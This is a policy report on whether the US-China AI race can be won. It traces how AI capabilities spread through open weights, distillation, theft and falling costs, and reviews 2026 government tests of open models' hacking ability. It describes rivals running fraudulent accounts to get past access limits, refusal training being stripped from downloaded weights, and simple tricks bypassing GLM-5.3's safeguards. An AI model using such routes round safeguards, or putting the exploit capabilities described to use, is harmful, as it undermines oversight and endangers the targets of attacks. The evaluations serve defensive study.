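# Can the US-China AI race be won? The argument from the spread of dangerous capabilities

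## The argument and the terms it uses

Many American officials describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race with China that the United States must win. Some legal scholars, technology analysts and social scientists reply that no country can win it in a meaningful sense, because the abilities that make AI dangerous spread beyond whoever develops them first. Rival laboratories reproduce them, and some developers publish whole models that anyone can download, including criminals and small states. A country that pulled ahead would then keep its advantage only briefly, and would face much the same dangers as everyone else. Some of these critics conclude that governments should handle those dangers together, as a problem for all of humanity.

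The disagreement turns partly on how easily people can copy an AI system, and that takes a few terms to explain.

### Models, copies and lags

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very large collection of numbers, called *weights*. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights as the model processes huge quantities of text and other data, until its answers are good enough to use. Training is expensive, but the finished weights are a computer file that can be copied for almost nothing. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without its developer's help or knowledge.

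An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify it, and the developer cannot recall it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some of these models need specialised hardware while others run on a personal device, and that most of the capable ones are now Chinese, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. Developers usually train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a person who has the weights can remove that refusal with further training. The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights on machines it controls and gives users only the model's answers, so it can monitor how customers use the model and cut off those who misuse it.

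The *frontier* is the highest capability that any released model has reached by a given date. A *lag* is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its appearance in some other group of models, such as open-weight ones. If a closed model first manages a certain kind of cyberattack in January and an open-weight model manages it in July, the lag for that attack is six months. Hedlin cites a British government estimate of four to seven months for cyber capabilities. When the frontier moves fast, even a model only six months behind may be far weaker than the best one. But an attack that was dangerous in January is still dangerous in July unless someone has defended against it in the meantime, and much of what follows depends on this.

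*Compute* is the computing power needed to train and run models. It comes mostly from specialised chips, which can't be copied like files, so American governments have tried to slow China by restricting its access to hardware. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo traces this policy to "compute governance", the idea that restricting hardware is a way to control AI development, and to the sweeping export controls of October 2022. *Distillation* is the training of one model on the outputs of another, so that the new model picks up some of the older one's abilities. It gives rivals a partial way around the hardware restrictions. Because it requires only the older model's answers and no stolen weights, rivals can partly copy the abilities of even a closed model.

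### The race framing

The fullest official statement of the view that this argument opposes is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which has "Winning the Race" printed above its title. The plan says that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits, and that America must win this race as it won the space race. It proposes to cut regulation, build data centres and power supply faster, export American AI to allies and enforce the chip controls more strictly. It also calls for the government to encourage open-weight models because models that become global standards have "geostrategic value".

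These aims conflict. In the government's web summary of *America's AI Action Plan*, officials say they want to stop adversaries from free-riding on American innovation. Yet a laboratory in Beijing can download an American open-weight model as easily as a startup in Ohio can. A government might reconcile the two aims by guarding its best models and encouraging firms to publish weaker ones. Still, officials evidently use "winning" to mean at least two things: having the most capable AI, which the spread of capabilities undoes, and having the most widely used AI, which it may well help.

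Pete Hegseth's statement probably goes furthest of the official statements of 2026. Many officials praise speed, but he also explicitly accepted a safety risk to get it. In *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a memorandum of 9 January, the Secretary of War told the Pentagon's leaders that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend.

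On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, on the administration's AI site, still describes a race, now for "global dominance in super intelligence", and promises that the nation will win it. The new term covers all AI, including ordinary chatbots. Researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a system far more capable than any human, as does the rest of this report.

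Trump had given a reason for racing earlier that month, just after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Trump answered that he wanted to keep the lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins", and argued that winning would itself help to deal with the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). In July, he had called for some guard rails, but as few as possible, according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson took a similar position in September, supporting some safety measures but warning that losing the edge over China would threaten national security.

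Politicians in both parties hold this view. Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) quotes the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer's warning that if America fell behind China in AI, it would fall behind everywhere, from its economy to its schools. It also quotes Vice President JD Vance, who feared that if Americans paused they could end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. Both men worry about losing the race, and showing that nobody can win it does not by itself answer that worry.

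### The argument in six steps

Different writers stress different parts of the case against the race. Set out in full, it runs as follows.

1. Winning the race means holding something that others lack, for long enough to matter.
2. AI capabilities spread quickly from their first developer to others.
3. Dangerous capabilities have already spread in this way.
4. A national lead therefore neither stays exclusive nor protects the country that holds it.
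5. Racing makes matters worse.
6. Governments should therefore treat the problem as humanity's, and not as a contest between nations.

The first step depends heavily on what "long enough to matter" means. A six-month lead is a poor basis for lasting dominance, but it may be plenty of time to repair a hospital's software before attackers get the tool that finds its flaws. Whether a lead is long enough therefore depends on what the leader plans to do with the time, as well as on how fast capabilities spread. Some supporters of the race would also reject the definition of winning, since a country that wants its models to become the world's standard wins when other countries adopt them.

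Evidence that AI capabilities spread in general does not establish that dangerous ones do. Chatbots that write good essays could be widely available while the ability to help design a pathogen stayed with a few firms, because those firms withheld it or because using it took rare skills and equipment. The claim therefore has to be checked separately for each dangerous capability.

The fourth step contains two claims, and the one about protection is harder to establish. A criminal with last year's model only has to beat the defences of the company or water utility he attacks, not the Pentagon's, so being ahead may give a country little safety. The leader could use its better models to strengthen those defences first, but whether this works depends on how quickly help reaches the weakest targets. Vance and Schumer's worry also remains, since a country might gain nothing lasting from being six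 months ahead and still suffer badly from being five years behind. The first four steps therefore do not show that a country can safely drop out of the race. If they are true, they support refusing to sacrifice much safety for a lead that will soon be gone.

The claim that racing makes matters worse is causal and needs separate evidence. If capabilities would appear and spread at the same speed whatever Washington did, a government could accept that the race has no winner and still see no harm in racing.

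### Who makes the argument, and where they stop

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci set out much of this reasoning early, in a February 2025 New York Times essay, *The dangerous A.I. nonsense that Trump and Biden fell for*, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a model on a par with America's best despite American limits on chip sales. Politicians compared the release to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957 that Americans took as proof that they were falling behind. Schumer did so in the Senate within days, as Liu and Widder (2026) recall in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*. Tufekci thought the comparison was wrong, arguing that America could not re-establish its dominance this time because the technology, data and expertise were already spread around the world.

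Tufekci based the case on a contrast between AI and nuclear weapons. Governments slowed the spread of the bomb by restricting enriched uranium, monitoring certain scientists and sending inspectors into laboratories. Only a few specialists could have developed it, and each new bomb takes steel and fissile material. The core idea behind today's AI, she wrote, dates from the 1940s, and some models fit on a USB stick that anyone can plug into another laptop. She called containment a self-serving fiction of an industry that wanted the government to hobble its competitors. She argued that the government should instead prepare society by hardening computer networks, which would also help against ordinary hackers, and by paying attention to how companies and states could use the AI they already have to entrench their power.

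The essay is stronger on copying models than on making them. Tufekci herself says that large data sets and then powerful graphics processors made rapid progress possible, and processors can't be copied the way models can. She granted that DeepSeek might have amassed forbidden chips and that OpenAI suspected it of taking some of its work, but she set both points aside because DeepSeek and others could keep doing whatever it had done. That seems too quick. If Chinese firms rely on smuggled chips or on distilling American models, a government that closes those routes might lengthen the lag even if it cannot stop the spread. Writing in early 2025, she could also raise the danger to cybersecurity only as a possibility, so the third step of the argument, that dangerous capabilities have already spread, needs later evidence.

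Tufekci does not take the sixth step. Her advice is for one country, which can harden its own networks without consulting any other. Other proponents stop at different points. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that technical advantages disappear within months, so governments that drop safety rules for speed give up lasting protection for a temporary lead. He recommends stronger regulation. Arbel and Tokson, who are law professors, think knowledge leaks so readily that a leader who speeds up also speeds up its rivals, and they want the United States to lead in safe and reliable AI. Graylin and Triolo (2025) state their conclusion in their title, *There Can Be No Winners in a US-China AI Arms Race*. Triolo has since argued that no globally acceptable safety rules are possible without China's government and companies, which comes closest to the sixth step. Hedlin starts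 from the same spread of open-weight models but draws a competitive conclusion, that the United States should make safer open models a national priority or cede the field to China.

So people can agree about spread and still recommend anything from domestic regulation to more intense competition with Beijing. The sixth step requires two premises that the first five do not supply. The first, about values, is that harm to people abroad should count in a government's decisions, or at least that no government can protect its own citizens while others leave theirs exposed. The second, about feasibility, is that rival states can agree on limits, check that the others keep to them, and do better that way than each would alone. Rapid spread may make this harder, since every new holder of a capability is another party that an agreement has to bind.

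### Two arguments that resemble it

Some critics reject the race because they fear losing control of what it produces. If a laboratory builds a superintelligence and cannot make it do what people want, the builder loses along with everyone else. Arbel and Tokson discuss this case separately from leaky knowledge, and compare racing under such conditions to running at "a brick wall". Abiri also keeps it separate, as a long-term danger that comes after disinformation and biological weapons. This fear does not depend on spread, because a single uncontrolled system in a well-guarded building would be enough. If researchers found a way to make every model do exactly what its user asked, the fear of losing control would fade, but the problem of spread would remain, because anyone who downloaded a model could use it to do harm.

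Others say that the United States has misjudged its opponent. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, argues that Beijing wants AI that is cheap, open-weight and easy to export, and that it seeks dominance more through wide adoption than through the most powerful model. Liu and Widder ask more broadly how real the race is. The answer depends on Chinese plans and spending, but the argument from spread does not. It would apply even if Beijing were racing toward the same goal as Washington, and it counts against a Chinese official's hope of winning as much as an American's. But if Osaji is right about Beijing's preference for open weights, China's own strategy is one of the channels through which capabilities spread, both to America's enemies and to China's.

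## How AI capabilities spread beyond the laboratory that built them

A capability can spread from its first developer as a finished model, as knowledge of how to build one, or just as news that someone has built one. A finished model helps anyone with the hardware to run it, including criminals. Knowledge and news mainly help those who can afford to train their own model, which at the frontier means large companies and a few states. Capabilities may therefore spread quickly among laboratories and slowly to everyone else, or the reverse.

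### Publication and staff moves

Every rival can read a paper's methods the day it is published, though a team may need months to make them work at scale. In 2017 Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Arbel and Tokson recount how OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used that design to overtake Google.

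Leading laboratories have become more secretive. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) observe in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of these details about GPT-4 in 2023. They conclude that new methods now spread mainly when employees change companies.

American laboratories kept their methods secret, but DeepSeek published technical reports explaining how it held down the cost of its V3 model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) highlights some of the methods. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) but uses only 37 billion of them at each step, and DeepSeek trained it with less precise arithmetic to save hardware. According to Grogan, American laboratories already knew these techniques and had invented several of them.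 Even so, Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's work after the release of its R1 model in January 2025, so methods travel in both directions.

People also carry knowledge that isn't in any paper, such as a sense of which experiments are worth the money. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. He had earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, interned at Google Brain and Meta, and turned down a job at Apple before returning to China, according to Elly Rostoum's essay for CEPA, a policy institute. But Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, earned both his degrees at Zhejiang University and reportedly made a point of hiring researchers trained in China. Tighter American rules on foreign students or staff might have slowed Moonshot, but they would have done little to slow DeepSeek.

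### Open-weight release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, others get the whole model at once without repeating any of the training. Pilz and colleagues call this spread irreversible, since the developer cannot take the model back or keep its safeguards in place. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and was reportedly the first open-weight model to beat closed rivals on a major coding benchmark.

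Developers can also use each release to train other models. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models based on Llama and on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and published those weights too. DeepSeek's terms expressly allow other developers to train on R1's outputs.

The main obstacle to using a very large open model is hardware. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3's weights fill 1.4 terabytes, dozens of times the memory of an ordinary laptop, so its user has to divide the model among many specialised chips. These chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand exceeds supply, as the research group Epoch AI notes in *Our latest work*. A state, a company or a rich criminal group can buy or rent them. Someone with only a laptop would have to pay a hosting company to run K3, and that company could choose to watch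 for misuse and cut the customer off.

Smaller models remove this obstacle after a further delay. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less on several general tests. QOSHE's *China's AI Heist* (2026), a repost from Foreign Affairs, cites a Stanford study in which the share of queries that models on local devices could answer accurately rose from 23 per cent in 2023 to 71 per cent in 2025. Neither finding covers dangerous capabilities, which may be harder to fit into a small model than general knowledge.

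### Distillation

To distil a closed model, a rival has to send it a great many prompts and collect the answers. Laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

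Most of the prompts concerned coding, software tool use and multi-step reasoning. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gives the rival worked steps to train its model on. A rival can also start copying a new model very soon after its release. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

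Anthropic responded with better detection, stricter checks on new accounts and warnings to other companies, but the practice continued. 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026) reports figures Anthropic gave in September of over 23 million exchanges by Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million by DeepSeek within 14 days of July. DeepSeek's total for those two weeks was about 80 times the total Anthropic had given for it in February.

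In September, Anthropic also accused both companies of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and passing off Claude's answers as their own. 林 reports that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Forwarding gives the rival's customers Claude's abilities only while the fraudulent accounts last. Distillation trains the rival's model on saved answers, which puts some of those abilities into the rival's own weights, where Anthropic can't reach them.

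A distilled model can learn only from what the original model outputs, which may limit the spread of dangerous capabilities. K3 does well on general tests but much worse than the leading American models at developing cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference, since Anthropic's filters block advanced requests of this kind and Claude's answers would therefore contain little for K3 to learn from. If so, the filters protect against copying as well as misuse by customers. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking, or the hardest attacks may require a stronger model overall.

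### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, a week after K3's launch, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most powerful models (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia chips covered by American export controls. China rejected the accusation and said its AI industry had advanced independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026).

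Moonshot's best-known reply was a post on X by an employee, Randy Xian, not a company statement. He wrote that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) found that several AI experts sided with Moonshot. They saw no evidence for the charge and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. When Anthropic published a longer list of accusations in September, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg.

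Xian's dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's outputs, because training a model of that size takes far longer than two weeks. They are weaker evidence that Fable contributed nothing, since a developer can add another model's answers in the last stage of training. They also don't show whether Moonshot used older Claude models. Anthropic said in February that Moonshot was already distilling those models, and had traced the campaign partly through account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is fairly specific, but only Anthropic holds the records, and it competes with Moonshot for customers.

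So Moonshot probably collected Claude's answers on a large scale. It is far less clear how much of K3's ability came from them, and that matters more for the argument about spread. Anthropic says that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on American models. It also says that distillation at this scale takes advanced chips, which it counts as a reason to keep restricting those chips. Rostoum thinks the success of Moonshot and DeepSeek shows mainly that Chinese researchers are talented. Closing the accounts would lengthen the lag if Anthropic is right, but would make little difference if Rostoum is.

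Whether unauthorised distillation is theft is a separate dispute. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies signed a letter asking policymakers not to confuse distillation with unlawful misappropriation, and OpenAI added its name a few days later. According to Just Security, OpenAI had itself complained to a House of Representatives committee in February that DeepSeek employees had got round its access limits to harvest its models' outputs.

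### Theft of weights or methods

A thief who copied a closed model's weights would get all of the model's abilities, including those that distillation misses. Some of the filters that block dangerous requests to Claude are separate programs on Anthropic's machines, so stolen weights would run without them.

Arbel and Tokson consider AI companies easier targets than the classified facilities that guard nuclear secrets, because model weights sit in networked data centres owned by private firms. They add that the pressure to move fast makes security worse. Their evidence that theft has already happened is thinner. They point to at least one known breach of a major AI company, in which intruders took proprietary data, but this does not show that a rival has run a stolen frontier model. Spies keep their successes secret, so the public record may well understate the problem.

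Theft also spreads a capability less widely than publication does, at least at first. A government that stole a model would have good reason to keep it to itself. The model would reach criminals only if that government sold it, published it or lost control of it.

### Rediscovery

Sometimes a rival can reproduce a capability after learning only that it is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which works through many intermediate steps before it answers and so uses more computing power on hard questions. Researchers had long speculated that extra computation at this stage would unlock new abilities, but they did not know whether it would work at scale. OpenAI said little about its methods, but Arbel and Tokson argue that competitors learned from the release that the approach worked and redirected their efforts towards it. Four months later DeepSeek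 released R1, whose reasoning Grogan judges to be as good as o1's or better.

The lag between o1 and R1 was even shorter, about a month, if measured from the full version of o1, which Epoch AI dates to 17 December 2024. DeepSeek then published R1's weights, so others could use the model without having to rediscover how to build it.

This is the best case for rapid spread among laboratories, but it does not show what rediscovery alone can do. DeepSeek may have been working on reasoning models before September 2024, and if OpenAI's complaint to Congress is correct, it may also have learned from OpenAI's outputs. Either way, withholding the method gained OpenAI only months. A government could do little to prevent rediscovery, since a company cannot sell a new ability without revealing that it exists. But rediscovery takes skilled researchers and a lot of compute, so it helps other laboratories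 long before it helps individuals.

### The falling cost of training

Training also gets cheaper every year, because chips perform more operations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image recognition system to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" distinguishes two effects of rising compute efficiency. Under the *access effect*, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. Under the *performance effect*, a given budget buys better performance each year, so the leader advances as well. In the paper's example, a large company is the first to train a model with a new ability. A medium-sized company does so later, and eventually an individual does too, but by then the large company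 has a considerably better model.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates how fast algorithms improve. It uses results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, then compares the compute needed to reach a given point on the scale at different dates. Its central estimate is that the compute needed falls sixfold each year. At that rate, a result that first took *C* operations would take *C*/6ᵗ operations after *t* years. The table applies this to a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train.

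| Years later | Operations needed to repeat the original result (access effect) | What 10²⁶ operations are worth, counted in operations at the original efficiency (performance effect) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would match the leader's present model in about 15 months, because a sixfold yearly gain in compute efficiency compounds to roughly tenfold over that time. The follower would still be 15 months behind, since the leader would have advanced too. The access effect therefore supports the claim that no capability stays exclusive, while the performance effect explains how the same company or country can stay ahead for years.

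Leading developers have also raised their budgets. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, better algorithms alone add about 0.3 points a year to what a fixed amount of compute can achieve, while the frontier rises by about 0.55 points a year. A developer whose compute never grew would therefore need nearly two years to match one year of progress at the frontier. It would still gain abilities that only the leaders once had, but it would fall further behind them each year.

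The sixfold figure is very uncertain. It rests on three families of Llama models, whose results ranged from no improvement to a 50-fold yearly fall. If the number of operations fell 50-fold each year, the original result would take only 4 × 10²² operations after two years. Ho and colleagues also assumed the same rate for small and large models. They left out distilled models, so a follower that trains on a rival's answers might catch up faster than the table implies. The dollar cost should fall somewhat faster than the number of operations if chips keep improving, unless shortages push up their prices.

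Published training costs can make catching up look easier than it is. Grogan cites a reported figure of under $6 million for R1, but such figures usually cover only the final training run and leave out failed experiments, salaries and chip purchases. Compute may be a weaker barrier in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. They add that similar specialised tools could help someone develop biological weapons.

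### The falling cost of running a model

A developer pays once to train a model, and whoever runs it pays for each answer. Someone who downloads open weights pays only to run the model.

That cost has been falling even faster than the first. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two.

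The price of reaching a given score falls fastest at first, at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches the score and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suspect that companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors arrive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists earlier estimates that range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. The decline may also slow because, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out, models below a certain size probably can't have a given ability.

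Both models in the science example are closed, so OpenAI can still monitor their users and cut them off. A lower price does not put a capability outside its developer's control unless an open-weight model offers it too. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than people think, because those companies' own models are becoming cheaper as well as better. This is a fair point about customers, but a criminal who wants to avoid monitoring would still have reason to choose the open model, even at a higher price.

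### Where spread is slow

Some technologies have stayed in few hands for decades. Arbel and Tokson name stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on computer chips, as the strongest counterexamples to their view. In both cases, the leaders' advantage depends on factories, enormous investment and tacit knowledge, which workers acquire through practice and can't fully write down. Arbel and Tokson think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, services that let outsiders query a model, and the hiring of rivals' researchers.

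The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because AI itself depends on advanced chips. A country can copy a model in an afternoon and still be unable to make the chips needed to train its successor or run a million copies. Arbel and Tokson partly concede this when they write that a lasting lead may depend on chip design, lithography, data centres and electricity. AI hardware therefore spreads far more slowly than models do, and it limits how many people can use a large model at once more than it limits who can use one at all.

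Tacit skill slows rival laboratories too. Pilz and colleagues caution that compute alone does not guarantee a powerful model, because training one across a huge number of chips is difficult engineering that takes talented researchers. Someone who downloads the finished weights can do without most of that skill, but may still lack the expertise to act on the model's answers, such as the laboratory experience needed to turn written instructions into a working pathogen.

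## How far dangerous capabilities have already spread

Hacking is the easiest of these capabilities to check. In 2026, government agencies in Britain, the United States and Japan tested leading open-weight models and compared them with closed ones. Biological capabilities are harder to check, because a model can do well on a written test without giving anyone much help in making a weapon. In both fields, it also matters who can run the models and what people have done with them.

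### The British measurement of the lag

The estimate of four to seven months that Hedlin cites comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with closed models that performed about as well, and counted the time between their release dates as the lag.

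They used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking encryption. Eighteen of the tasks need only a general technical background, 25 need one to three years' experience in cybersecurity, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than that. Each model had five attempts at each task.

The second kind was a simulated computer network in which the model had to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. The main one, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes).

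On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4 Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it was released. So the range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 on both kinds of test, but V4 Pro only on the short tasks.

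The same institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the lag as *preparation time*, the time defenders have to act before a frontier capability becomes available without safeguards. By this measure, preparation time has shrunk by about a third.

The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in each comparison always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost 28 cents. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make many more attempts with the weaker model, which may partly compensate for its lower success rate.

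AISI lists several limits. The simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that succeeds there may still fail against a well-run company. There are only a few such networks, which makes the seven-month figure weaker evidence than the four-month one. When a model stalls halfway, the test can't show whether it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The researchers also think they slightly underestimated the open models, because they made no special effort to get the best out of them.

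The most important limit here is that the closed models GLM-5.2 matched all date from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen since it began testing in 2023. In its July study, the institute could not tell whether open models would match these jumps as quickly.

### Kimi K3 in the joint British and American test

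The first strong candidate was Moonshot's Kimi K3. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it shortly before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

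K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already done this, the best in six or seven attempts out of ten. The two agencies concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

K3 did much worse at writing *exploits*, programs that use a flaw in software to make it do something its makers did not intend. The agencies used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. For each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, a model must build the most powerful exploit it can. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The worst outcome for a target is "arbitrary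 code execution", in which the attacker can make it run any code. The leading models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 on none.

Filters that limit what rivals can learn by distillation may account for part of that difference. Irregular, a private testing company, thinks K3 also trails the frontier because it is less reliable than the best closed models over a long operation, though it has most of the necessary knowledge. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to complete any of the company's long attack scenarios, which no publicly evaluated model could do at the end of 2025. K3 completed none of a harder set of tests that involve finding new flaws in real software. The government results only partly fit Irregular's explanation, since K3 did relatively better on the long network attack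 than on the exploits.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The agencies called their assessment preliminary. They ran only some of their usual tests, and K3's place on CAISI's overall scale of hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone.

### GLM-5.3 and the jump of April 2026

Three weeks after that assessment, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published the weights.

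Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, because it could build complete exploits by itself and the company expected other models to follow. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that such models "have now arrived". They found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits without human help. In their simulated tests, simple tricks bypassed its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview.

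Anthropic sells a competing product and gains if customers and governments think a free rival is dangerous. But Japan's AI Safety Institute, which has no such interest, reached a similar result after first reaching the opposite one. On 2 October it reported, based on GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open models only to a limited extent. It then ran GLM-5.3 through the same 41 ExploitBench tasks, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) describes.

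The first run gave GLM-5.3 an average of 0.61 points out of 16, well below its predecessor. The testers found in the logs that the model had never submitted anything to the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that affected whether the model used its reasoning mode and could see its earlier reasoning, then ran the tests again. GLM-5.3 now averaged 8.34 points. GLM-5.2 scored 3.37 under the same conditions, and the closed Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 5.22. GLM-5.3 reached the highest severity on eight flaws, Opus 4.8 on one and GLM-5.2 on none.

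The run took about 74 hours and cost an estimated $679, or about $85 for each flaw on which the model reached the top level. But the exploits targeted V8 running alone, without the other protections of a real browser. The flaws were also already known, so the model may have seen the solutions in its training data.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had caught up with the April jump on ExploitBench, but not with the frontier. CAISI gave Mythos Preview 57 per cent and, according to 日本時事新聞, GLM-5.3 about 9.8 points out of 16, or 61 per cent. CAISI counted GLM-5.3's best of three attempts, which inflates its score. By July the leading American models averaged 76 per cent. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about four and a half months after Mythos Preview was announced.

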